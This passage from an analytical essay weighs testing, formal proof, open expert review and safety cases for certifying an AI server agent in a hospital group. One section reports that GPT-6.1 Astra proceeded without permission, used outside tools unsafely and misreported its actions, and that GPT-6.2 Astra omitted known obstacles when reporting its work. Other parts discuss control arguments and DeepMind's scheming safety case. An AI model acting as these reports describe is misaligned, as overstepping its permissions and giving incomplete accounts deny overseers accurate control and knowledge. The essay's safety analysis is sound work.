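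A safe agent can also fail the test by chance. One that is ten times safer than the target still has a 26% chance of at least one severe action in 30 million tests. After one such action, the developer would need about 47 million tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the agent to fix the fault, they strictly have to start the count again.

AI companies replace their models too quickly for live experience to supply the missing evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In 75 days the server agent would complete about 205,000 tasks. Even if it completed them all without a severe action, the upper bound on the rate of severe actions would be one in 68,000 tasks, nearly 150 times the limit.

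By the same rule, a clean early stage does little to justify a large later one. After n clean tasks, the expected number of severe actions in the next m tasks could still be as high as 3m/n. To keep that figure below 0.1, the next stage would have to be less than a thirtieth as long as all the earlier stages combined, and no company expands that slowly. The better argument for staged release is that it limits the damage from each failure, for instance by starting the agent in one clinic with hourly backups.

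### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Two papers from 1993 addressed this problem for software on which lives depend. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls. A common requirement for these systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

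Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the testing. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but they found that this still needs far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. The gain depends on the versions failing independently, but in experiments, separately written programs had often failed on the same inputs. Proving independence at such low failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing. A developer who adds a second AI model to check the server agent's commands faces the same difficulty, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

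Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also asked how far earlier evidence could help. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose the hospital group knows nothing about the agent and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

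∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If n and m are both a million, this is almost exactly one half. After a year without a severe action, the group would have only even odds of a second such year. It would need nine clean years to be 90% confident of a clean tenth. Littlewood and Strigini found the same even odds for hours of failure-free operation.

A developer usually knows more than that, and this prior knowledge can change the answer substantially. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has a dangerous fault, and it then passes 50,000 tests. If the fault would show up once in 10,000 tasks, a faulty agent had only a 0.7% chance of passing them all, so the probability of a fault drops from 50% to about 0.7%. If the fault would show up once in a million tasks, a faulty agent had a 95% chance of passing, so the probability drops only to about 49%.

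If the developer was already 99% sure that there was no one-in-a-million fault, the same 50,000 clean tests raise that confidence only to about 99.05%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a test of realistic length can't provide very high confidence unless people start with almost that much. They thought that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to solve the problem.

Part of the prior could come from a proof about the permission gate or from the record of an earlier version of the agent. But that record counts only to the extent that the new version behaves like the earlier one, and in September 2026 OpenAI found that one of its new models behaved worse.

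### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complex tasks with less human help, and planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Internal tests showed an improvement on "model laziness", the company's term for stopping before a task is finished. But the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

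This is the best recent example of the method working. The tests found a fault in a finished model, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of it. OpenAI had to look for the cause afterwards, which suggests that nobody had predicted the fault from how the model was trained. But one success does not show how many faults such tests miss, and the faults that ordinary tests find are far more common than one in ten million.

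How OpenAI judged the results is less clear. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her published remarks don't include a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether a slightly better one would have been released.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to reward the correct behaviour in further training. The next version released to the public was GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating why.

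The company therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one form of honest reporting, less than two months after it had withheld another model partly for inaccurate reports. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misstating an action. The published comparison with GPT-6 Astra also does not show how much OpenAI improved on the withheld model. But even an omission could matter in a hospital. If the server agent reported installing a security update but left out the two machines where the installation failed, nobody would know to fix them.

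## The case for open criticism by other experts

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.2 Astra was fit for release despite its incomplete reports. Supporters of open criticism want outsiders to challenge such a decision before anyone trusts it. They want the same for proofs and test records, because somebody has to notice when a proof has a gap or a test measures the wrong thing.

The classic argument for this view comes from mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a proof is a message to other mathematicians and settles nothing by itself. A mathematician shows it to colleagues at a blackboard, writes it up if they find it plausible, and sends it to a journal, where referees read it. Later readers put the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. If the result survives all this without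 leading to a contradiction, mathematicians come to believe it.

Open criticism can be slow. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood did not find the fatal flaw until eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues stress that another mathematician, not formal logic, caught the error. They also cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignore. The lack of criticism is not evidence for or against those theorems, and the same is true of the Friendly AI approach that Wang's colleagues ignored.

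### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues predicted that formal verification of software would fail because program proofs would never get the attention that mathematicians give each other's proofs. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a tedious 20,000-line verification. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote. Mathematicians read each other's proofs partly to borrow ideas, but a program proof may be useless for any other program, even one that differs by a single line.

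Computers have since taken over much of the reading. W. D. Maurer replied in 1979 that programmers already trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and could learn to trust a verifier in the same way. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) cites machine-checked proofs for compilers, parts of operating systems and the four-colour theorem. It also describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on a large amount of computation. After three years the referees believed it was correct but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to check it by computer.

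The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected at the time that nobody should decide a theorem's correctness by "a general election". In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he wrote that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions about verification. The record since then supports him. For the server agent's permission gate, a program can check the proof, so people need to read only the theorem and its assumptions.

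One of the 1979 warnings has held up better. De Millo and colleagues observed that engineers who feel certain a structure is right tend to remove its backups, which makes any failure worse. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language built for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. A hospital group that cancelled its hourly backups because the gate came with a proof would make the same mistake.

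### Whether the specification is right

De Millo and colleagues also raised an objection that no proof checker can remove. People start with an informal idea of what they want, and somebody has to translate it into a formal program. That translation cannot itself be formal. Maurer accepted this. He answered that a proof can settle whether a program meets its specification, but whether the specification meets the users' expectations is an informal question, and a demonstration of correctness must address both questions.

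Tests can also miss harms that the specification leaves out. Suppose the server agent's specification counts only erasing patient records and copying them outside the group as severe. The agent installs an approved update that stops the nurses on one ward from opening their medication charts for forty minutes. The gate permits the command, and the test log records no violation. A nurse who read the specification beforehand could have pointed out that it didn't cover losing access to the charts.

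A trial on one ward would also have exposed the mistake, so it is a slight overstatement to say, as some advocates would, that only criticism can reveal such a mistake. But the trial would produce only a log and some complaints, and a person would still have to decide that the specification was at fault.

A specification can also go wrong gradually. De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins, and that in practice engineers keep adjusting each to fit the other. If the developer adds a command to the permitted list every time the gate stops the agent from finishing a task, the list turns into a description of whatever the agent does. The proof remains valid but protects against less with each addition. An outsider who compares the current list with the original has a good chance of noticing.

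Experts can show that a definition is vague or leaves something out, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a patient should bear. Google DeepMind has written that deciding whether a harm is severe is "the purview of society", not the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) replies that the company must at least say what scale of harm it means, since nobody can review an undefined claim. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. A leak of every record in a hospital group might well fall below that threshold, but the patients would probably still call the leak severe.

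Patients and staff therefore need their own say in the standard, perhaps through representatives who approve the list of severe actions and the limit of one in ten million tasks. Their approval would make the standard more legitimate, but experts would still have to judge whether the agent meets it.

### Ciphers that anyone may attack

Cryptographers have a regular procedure for criticism. Designers publish encryption methods, other people try to break them, and users adopt one that survives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) this way. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency issued its call in September 1997 and required entrants to make their algorithms public. It announced 15 candidates in August 1998, cut them to five a year later, and picked one, Rijndael, in October 2000. The standard followed in November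 2001.

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes the 37 conference papers and 136 sets of public comments that NIST received for the final stage alone. Nobody reported an attack on the full version of any of the five finalists, but the critics produced useful partial results. Each finalist scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attacked versions with fewer rounds. They broke up to 15 of the 20 rounds of RC6. They also broke 9 of the 14 rounds of Rijndael with its longest keys, in an attack that required encryptions under 255 related keys.

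These results gave NIST a rough idea of each design's safety margin, which it could not have formed if reviewers had reported nothing. But Nechvatal and colleagues warn against ranking designs by this measure. A simple design with familiar parts attracts more attacks in a short review, so it can look weaker than an unfamiliar design that nobody yet knows how to attack.

NIST later ran a competition to replace the encryption methods that a large quantum computer would break, and it went less smoothly. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) gives its history. Researchers submitted 82 designs by November 2017. NIST accepted 69 for the first round, then narrowed them to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. It named seven of those 15 as finalists, the designs it thought most likely to be ready for standardisation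 soon.

One finalist was Rainbow, a digital signature scheme. Cryptomathic's *NIST PQC Finalists Update* reports that Ward Beullens, a postdoctoral researcher at IBM Research, published a practical attack that recovers the secret key. The attack was published in 2022, more than four years after the competition's public review began.

SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, lasted slightly longer. Its designers had offered cash prizes for attacks. Researchers had found ways to exploit extra information that the two parties exchange, but these weakened only variants of the underlying method, not SIKE itself. In July 2022 Alagic and colleagues wrote that SIKE "seems promising but needs further study", and NIST moved it to a fourth round. Before the end of the year, Castryck and Decru had broken it with an attack that needs no quantum computer, according to the security firm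 Encryption Consulting.

Critics also broke GeMSS, another signature scheme, during the third round, bringing the total to three of the 15 designs that entered it. All 15 had already survived more than two and a half years of public scrutiny, and the three were broken within the next two and a half. The sample is small, and NIST had kept some of the designs for variety or because they needed more study. Still, these breaks show that a few years without a successful attack don't make a design safe.

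Critics broke all three schemes before NIST had made any of them a standard, so in that sense the competition worked. They also found a flaw in the security proof of SPHINCS+, and NIST selected the scheme after its designers corrected the flaw. But the years in which Rainbow went unbroken were weak evidence that it was secure. NIST has much more confidence in a candidate called Classic McEliece, largely because it builds on a scheme from 1978 and the best known attacks have improved very little since then.

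### When silence counts as evidence

Let q be the probability, before a review, that a design has a serious fault, and let d be the probability that the reviewers would find and report such a fault if it existed. If they report nothing, the probability of a fault becomes

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a fault. If reviewers had a 90% chance of finding any fault, a review that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, it lowers it to about 47%. Reviewers are likely to find a fault only if they are competent, can see enough, have enough time, are independent of the developer and gain something by finding one. Suppose each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, and reviewers find a fault if all five hold but not otherwise. Their chance of finding it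 is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and a review that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to about 40%.

Competent review is harder to achieve for AI than for ciphers. The AES critics shared well-tested methods of attack and could work through a complete design on paper. No comparable method exists for reading a model's weights, so even very able reviewers may see a fault without recognising it. Reviewers also need the right mix of skills, since a specialist in neural networks may know nothing about medication charts.

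Reviewers have access only if they can see the parts of a design where a fault could be. Entrants in the AES competition, for example, supplied full specifications and working code. A reviewer who gets only a summary of the server agent's test results can check the arithmetic but can't discover that the testers never tried a forged message from a supplier.

AI reviewers have far less time than cryptographers. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, while AES took almost five years from the first announcement to the published standard. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* says that NIST began looking for additional signature schemes in September 2022 and that the second round ended in May 2026, after 18 months of public analysis. Nine schemes remain, and the next conference is due in the first half of 2027, according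 to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026).

Critics should be independent of the developer, because those who depend on it for fees or future access may soften what they say. They should also be independent of one another, because ten reviewers with the same training may all miss the same fault. The rewards for finding faults also vary. A cryptographer who breaks a famous scheme can build a career on it, whereas an engineer who finds a fault in a client's AI agent may lose the client.

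Expert critics can miss an error even when they have every reason to find it. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. One of their proofs had to be wrong, but when the groups exchanged proofs, neither could find the error. A third group later produced a proof that agreed with the Americans. The original proofs consisted largely of complicated calculations, and De Millo and colleagues suspected that the theorem itself needed rethinking. A flawed design is hard to refute if it is hard to follow, and a trained network with billions of weights is much harder to follow than a proof in topology.

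### What to publish and what to keep secret

The comparison with cryptography is weakest on publication. People who use a cipher keep a key secret, so an attacker who knows the whole design still can't read their messages. A frontier model has nothing like a key, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model and try to train away its refusals. Since GPT-6.2 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, publishing its weights for critics to examine would also give criminals a powerful tool. Publishing a map of the hospital group's network would similarly help an intruder. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since rivals could copy an expensive training method for free.

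The usual reply is controlled access, in which reviewers work on the developer's own machines with the weights, training records and test logs. They sign a confidentiality agreement but keep the right to publish their conclusions, and they hold back dangerous details of any fault until the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a step toward this. Developers can also publish a good deal with little danger, including the specification, the safety argument and the rules for what testers count as a failure. Outsiders could review Google DeepMind's safety case only because the company had published it.

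The drawback of controlled access is that it excludes strangers. Anyone could try to break Rainbow, so NIST did not have to guess in advance who would succeed. Whoever chooses a panel will tend to pick people who are already well known, and if the developer chooses, it can also leave out its harshest critics. It would be better for the customer or a regulator to select the panel and guarantee its right to publish.

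Compulsory review could also favour large companies, which can more easily withstand months of delay. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, holds that developers should be responsible for proving their claims, but notes the concern that mandatory licensing would protect established firms from new competitors. It seems reasonable to keep the weights and the network map secret and publish the specification and the argument. Most people can criticise the published parts without special equipment, and a nurse's objection would be relevant to them.

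### Critics for the server agent

The hospital group could begin by inviting criticism of the permission gate and the definition of a severe action. The developer may replace the model every few months, but these parts can stay much the same for years, which gives experts time to criticize them seriously. The developer could publish the gate's code. If other hospitals adopted the same gate, more engineers would have a reason to try to break it. De Millo and colleagues recommended reusable software partly because more people would examine it.

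Each new model needs a faster review under controlled access. The hospital group would choose and pay the panel, which might include security engineers, researchers who study how training shapes a model's goals, and a nurse who has worked night shifts. The group would give the panel a copy of the network and the complete test logs, and pay a bonus for every severe fault. As in the AES competition, the panel could also attack weakened versions of the design. It would switch off the agent's safeguards one after another, starting with the human approvals, and count how many must be off before an attacker can get a record erased. If one is enough, the design has only a small margin of safety.

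The group can estimate d, the panel's chance of finding a fault, by planting faults, such as a forged approval that the gate wrongly accepts. If the panel finds all ten planted faults, the group can be 95% confident that it finds at least 74% of faults like these, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. At a detection rate of 74%, a review that finds no real fault lowers the probability that the design has one from 50% to about 21%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the remaining probability is higher.

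None of this lets the panel estimate how often the agent will fail. A careful reader may find a visible cause of a severe action, such as a badly written rule in the gate, even if it rarely leads to one. But if the cause is in the weights and shows up once in a million tasks, the panel could study the agent for months and never see it.

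## The case for combining all three in a safety case

Proof, demonstration and review are each weak where another is stronger, so many people now see them as complementary. A proof establishes what follows from a set of assumptions, and a demonstration shows what a system does in particular circumstances. Review is the best chance of finding an assumption or circumstance that the developer forgot.

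In Muehlhauser's early version of this idea, engineers test some parts of a Mars probe and prove properties of others. But there may be a hazard that none of the proofs, tests or reviews covers, so developers also need a safety case, which is a written explanation of why the evidence, taken together, is enough to show that the system is safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case before any major decision about a frontier model. An independent reviewer then examines it, and the company's leaders or a regulator decide. The safety case specifies the system and the setting in which its argument holds. It also sets objectives that define "safe enough", for example a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Its arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system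 meets those objectives. Proofs, tests and expert judgement can all serve as evidence, and the developer chooses the mix. The system counts as unsafe until the developer's argument is convincing.

Safety cases are much older than their use for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies were following fixed design rules without assessing the safety of the whole system.

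Buhl and colleagues list four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause serious harm. The developer can argue that the system is unable to, that controls prevent it, that the system can be trusted not to, or that another AI has vouched for it. In 2024 only the argument from inability had fairly well-established methods, and Buhl and colleagues expected it to stop working as AI systems became more capable. This has largely happened for hacking. The server agent's developer can't rely on inability either, and has to argue partly from control and partly from trust. Only the argument from trust is about alignment.

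### Seven kinds of evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies to find out how people build these cases. Most researchers use a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot reach the internet". Evidence is a record of facts, such as a log of blocked connections. The argument is the reason the facts support the claim, which test logs alone do not provide.

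Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families and link them to different types of reasoning. Deductive reasoning derives a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Inductive reasoning generalizes from observed cases to new ones, and statistical reasoning adds a measure of uncertainty. Abductive reasoning infers the explanation that best fits what happened. Analogical reasoning relies on a system's similarity to one people already trust. The table applies the seven families to the server agent.

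| Evidence | Example for the server agent | Reasoning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Test runs on a copy of the network | Inductive | Real tasks may differ from the tests |
| Comparative | Error rates against those of human administrators | Inductive or statistical | The comparison may be unfair, or the baseline unsafe |
| Risk models | Estimated chance that two safeguards fail together | Statistical | Assumptions such as independence may be false |
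| Expert judgement | A panel's list of ways to lose patient records | Abductive or analogical | Experts may overlook the same hazard |
| Formal methods | A proof about the permission gate | Deductive | The premises may not match the real system |
| Operational data | Logs from the first clinic | Statistical | The logs may describe an older version |
| Mechanistic | A study of what happens inside the network when the agent breaks a rule | Abductive or deductive | A plausible explanation may be wrong |

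Lee and colleagues conclude that "no single reasoning mode suffices for AI assurance." They are probably right, although one of their examples shows how easily a combined argument can go wrong. In it, an imaginary document-evaluation system passes its checks at four layers (policy, testing, controls and monitoring), and they deduce that it is acceptable and safe. The deduction is valid only if we add the premise that any system that passes those four checks is safe. Most of the uncertainty is in that premise, and the example contains no evidence for it.

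Many of the reviewed studies claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe. The studies often didn't say how recent or independent their evidence was. At most a tenth connected their claims to monitoring after deployment, which is a serious omission when developers replace their models every few months.

### A small case for the server agent

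The top claim could read: "For the next three months, in this hospital group, with these weights and this permission gate, the agent takes a severe unauthorised action in fewer than one task in ten million." By definition, a severe action can happen in only three ways: the agent gets round the gate, sends a forbidden command that the gate wrongly lets through, or does the damage with a permitted command. The developer can therefore deal with each possibility separately and still reach a conclusion about the whole. The argument also needs a good definition of a severe action, and an assurance that the hospital group installs the system that everyone examined.

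| Sub-claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The list of severe actions covers the harms that matter | Review by engineers, staff and patients' representatives | Harms that nobody on the panel imagined |
| The agent can act only through the gate | Inspection of the network and attacks by outside engineers | A forgotten account, or a new connection |
| The gate forwards only commands that its rules permit | Machine-checked proof | Whether the rules are right, and whether the running program matches the one in the proof |
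| The agent almost never does severe harm with permitted commands | Tests on a copy of the network, including attacks with forged messages | Whether the agent behaves the same way in real use |
| The installed weights, gate and settings are those that were examined | Digital fingerprints of the files | Later updates, and notes that the agent keeps between tasks |

The proof greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the gate lets the agent restore a backup or change access rights only after an administrator has opened a request, and this happens in one task in 1,000. If those are the only permitted commands that can do severe harm, the agent can fail in up to one in 10,000 of the tasks that involve them and still meet the target. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 30 million. At ten minutes each, one copy of the agent could finish them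 in about seven months. This reduction depends on the reviewers having correctly identified every dangerous command. If restarting a server can also destroy records, for example, the tests would leave out some of the tasks in which the agent can do severe harm.

Some engineers already work in roughly this way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) presents interviews with people who build telecom, automotive and other software, and one of them recommends that colleagues "box it in and prove it". Another insists that one AI system should write a program and a different one should write the guardrails around it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people who test their own code. The server agent's developer might let an AI model write the gate, but not the model that the gate has to contain.

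Like the gate theorem, this case could succeed even if the agent is not aligned. That may be good enough for a hospital administrator, but it is much less satisfactory for a more capable agent that might find ways round the controls, because the developer would then have to rely more on trust.

### Searching for defeaters

A safety case can look complete and still contain a bad step. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems, designed a stricter method to expose such steps. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask that arguments be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". If a team claims that its system is safe because it has dealt with five hazards, it must also claim, with evidence, that there are no others. They call this extra premise a side claim. A team that can't yet support one should insert a placeholder meaning "something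 missing here", so that readers can see the gap.

They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Many results would be just as likely if the claim were false, and such results are worth nothing however impressive they look. One measure they describe compares the probability of evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

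The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For example, 50,000 clean tests of the server agent score about 0.99 as evidence that it has no fault that shows up once in 10,000 tasks, because an agent with that fault would almost certainly have failed at least one. The same tests score only about 0.02 as evidence that it has no fault that shows up once in a million tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend calculating these figures, and think an informal judgement of low, medium or high brings most of the benefit.

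Even the wording of a result can conceal a problem. In one of their examples, a system is reported to have "passed N tests". If testers allow failures along the way, almost any system will eventually pass N tests. The team therefore has to claim N successive passes and no other failures, which is what the rule of three assumes.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the developer might have checked the program that marks the server agent's tests only against an earlier agent that couldn't change access rights, so the program may miss damage caused by changing them. The developer would have to check the program again and repeat the tests. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test run in which the agent restored last week's backup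 over this morning's records. The developer then has to change the system, perhaps by having the gate send every restored backup to a separate disk.

Some doubts will remain after all this work. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a team to accept them if it has examined each one and recorded a deliberate decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to AI, includes doubts about conditions outside the developer's control and suggests addressing them by monitoring the system in use. For the server agent, the hospital group might accept that a tired administrator will sometimes approve a request without reading it, and rely on hourly backups to limit the damage.

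Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This standard is very demanding for a trained network. They say a case loses this status if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and with billions of unreadable weights, that is nearly always possible. In practice, the best a developer can probably claim is that competent people searched hard and dealt with everything they found. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) kept this criterion and the debate over defeaters as their main tests of a case. They treat probabilities as an aid, for instance when a team has to decide whether extra confidence is worth its cost.

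A separate team can make the search harsher by writing a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. This team has the easier job, because it needs only one good defeater. For the server agent, the team might imagine an intruder who poses as a supplier and writes to an administrator asking for an urgent rollback. The administrator opens a request, the agent restores an old backup, and the hospital loses six hours of records. The gate has worked as proved, and the agent has done what it was told. The counter-case also shows that nobody decided whether an action counts as "unauthorised" when a person was tricked into approving it. Outside critics can write counter-cases too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes three, drafted by reviewers of Google DeepMind's published safety case.

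### Aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines

Older industries also combine analysis, testing and independent review, though they divide the work differently. Developers of aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard, which sets objectives for checking requirements, code and tests. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Rushby (2017) counts 71 at Level A, the most critical. The standard requires independence for 33 of these, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking. Level B has 69 objectives, 21 with independence, and Level D has 26, five with independence. Moving from Level B to Level A therefore adds only two objectives but requires independence for twelve more, so the main change is in who does the checking.

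A company can meet every objective in DO-178C without writing an overall argument that its software is safe. Rushby notes that if Level A software is convincingly safe, software at the lower levels must be less so, and asks for some measure of what is lost. A company writing a safety case would at least have to give an answer.

In some countries, according to Buhl and colleagues, nuclear regulators must approve an operator's safety case before granting a licence, and they commonly comment on early drafts. Some nuclear safety cases also include random tests that imitate the demands a system will face in use. This is practical for a safety system that acts rarely and has a modest reliability target. To show that such a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, a tiny fraction of the number the server agent would need without its gate.

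Medicines depend much more on demonstration, because nobody can derive a drug's effects on patients from its chemical structure. Companies test a drug in the laboratory, in animals and then in successive trials on people, and a regulator's own experts examine the results before approval. Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale.

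A trained model is more like a medicine than like aircraft software, since people discover most of its behaviour by trying it out. But a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that developers can retrain an AI model or give it new tools, and that a company building on another firm's model may not hear about the change. A server agent's safety case would need a rule that any such change suspends the case until someone has checked which claims still hold.

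### Confirmation bias and paper safety

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was lost in Afghanistan. Its safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and Haddon-Cave considered it essentially a paperwork exercise. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the kind of company where this happens, in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and very little time making it safe.

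Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. A team that sets out to show that its system is safe will look for evidence of safety and tend to overlook evidence of danger. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. This is a serious problem for AI companies, whose staff may own shares and face a launch date.

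Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but take the charge of bias seriously. They reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that companies write safety cases only after development ends. They also observe that people could ask the same hard questions about any safety activity. That is fair, because a company that runs tests without writing a safety case may also choose the tests it expects to pass. But this doesn't show that safety cases are effective. Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly think they are, but that there is little empirical evidence, partly because severe accidents are too rare to compare.

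Counter-cases and recorded defeaters are the most promising remedy, since they give somebody the job of looking for faults. But they can become paperwork too, because a developer that writes both the case and the counter-case can fill the counter-case with weak objections and refute them all. As with the review panel, the hospital group would do better to choose the team that writes the counter-case itself.

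### Safety that starts before the tests

Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain instead that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Habli is also one of the method's defenders. In their view, work on frontier AI concentrates on the moment of deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one of many steps in the argument for its safety.

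They would start with hazards, the possible sources of harm. Developers should try to remove each hazard, reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and record what remains. Before the server agent is trained, an engineer might note in a hazard log that a model scored only on closing requests could learn to bypass access checks. The developer would then change the scoring rule, test for that behaviour, watch for it after deployment, and document these steps in the safety case. A developer that began with the finished model might find the same fault, but only if its tests happened to provoke it.

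The complaint is largely justified, though a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who did recommend building the case during development and updating it after release. It is also unclear how much of the older practice will transfer. An engineer can usually predict what a thicker turbine blade will do, but nobody can reliably predict how a new scoring rule will change a model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods and many other quantitative techniques to work poorly on general-purpose networks. Until training is better understood, the safety case will have to rely more on tests of the finished model than it would for an engine.

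One of the borrowed principles is hard to apply to the worst risks. British safety law generally requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues admit that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite, and they suggest that this principle helps with the problem. It is hard to see how, because no burden is out of proportion to preventing an infinite loss. The principle works better for the server agent, because the hospital group can compare the price of more frequent backups with the harm of losing an hour of records.

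The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more broadly that safety cases harm people's thinking, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think he is describing badly done safety cases, since the point of a good one is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. His worry still has some force, because if a company must produce a convincing argument before launch, its staff have a reason to stop investigating once the argument looks convincing.

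Established practice offers a partial remedy by making a named person, the risk owner, decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For the server agent, that person should probably work for the hospital group, which would have to treat its patients without their records if the decision was wrong.

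## Can alignment be stated precisely enough to prove?

A safety case can include a proof only if somebody has written down exactly what to prove. Engineers have done this for several important programs, and supporters of proof think it could also be done for much of what an AI agent does. Critics think the method works only for properties that leave out most of what people worry about.

### The record in software

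The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always behaves as a 4,900-line specification requires, so the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and can't be subverted by a malformed request. All of this depends on their assumption that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, start-up code and processor cache management are correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C as verified.

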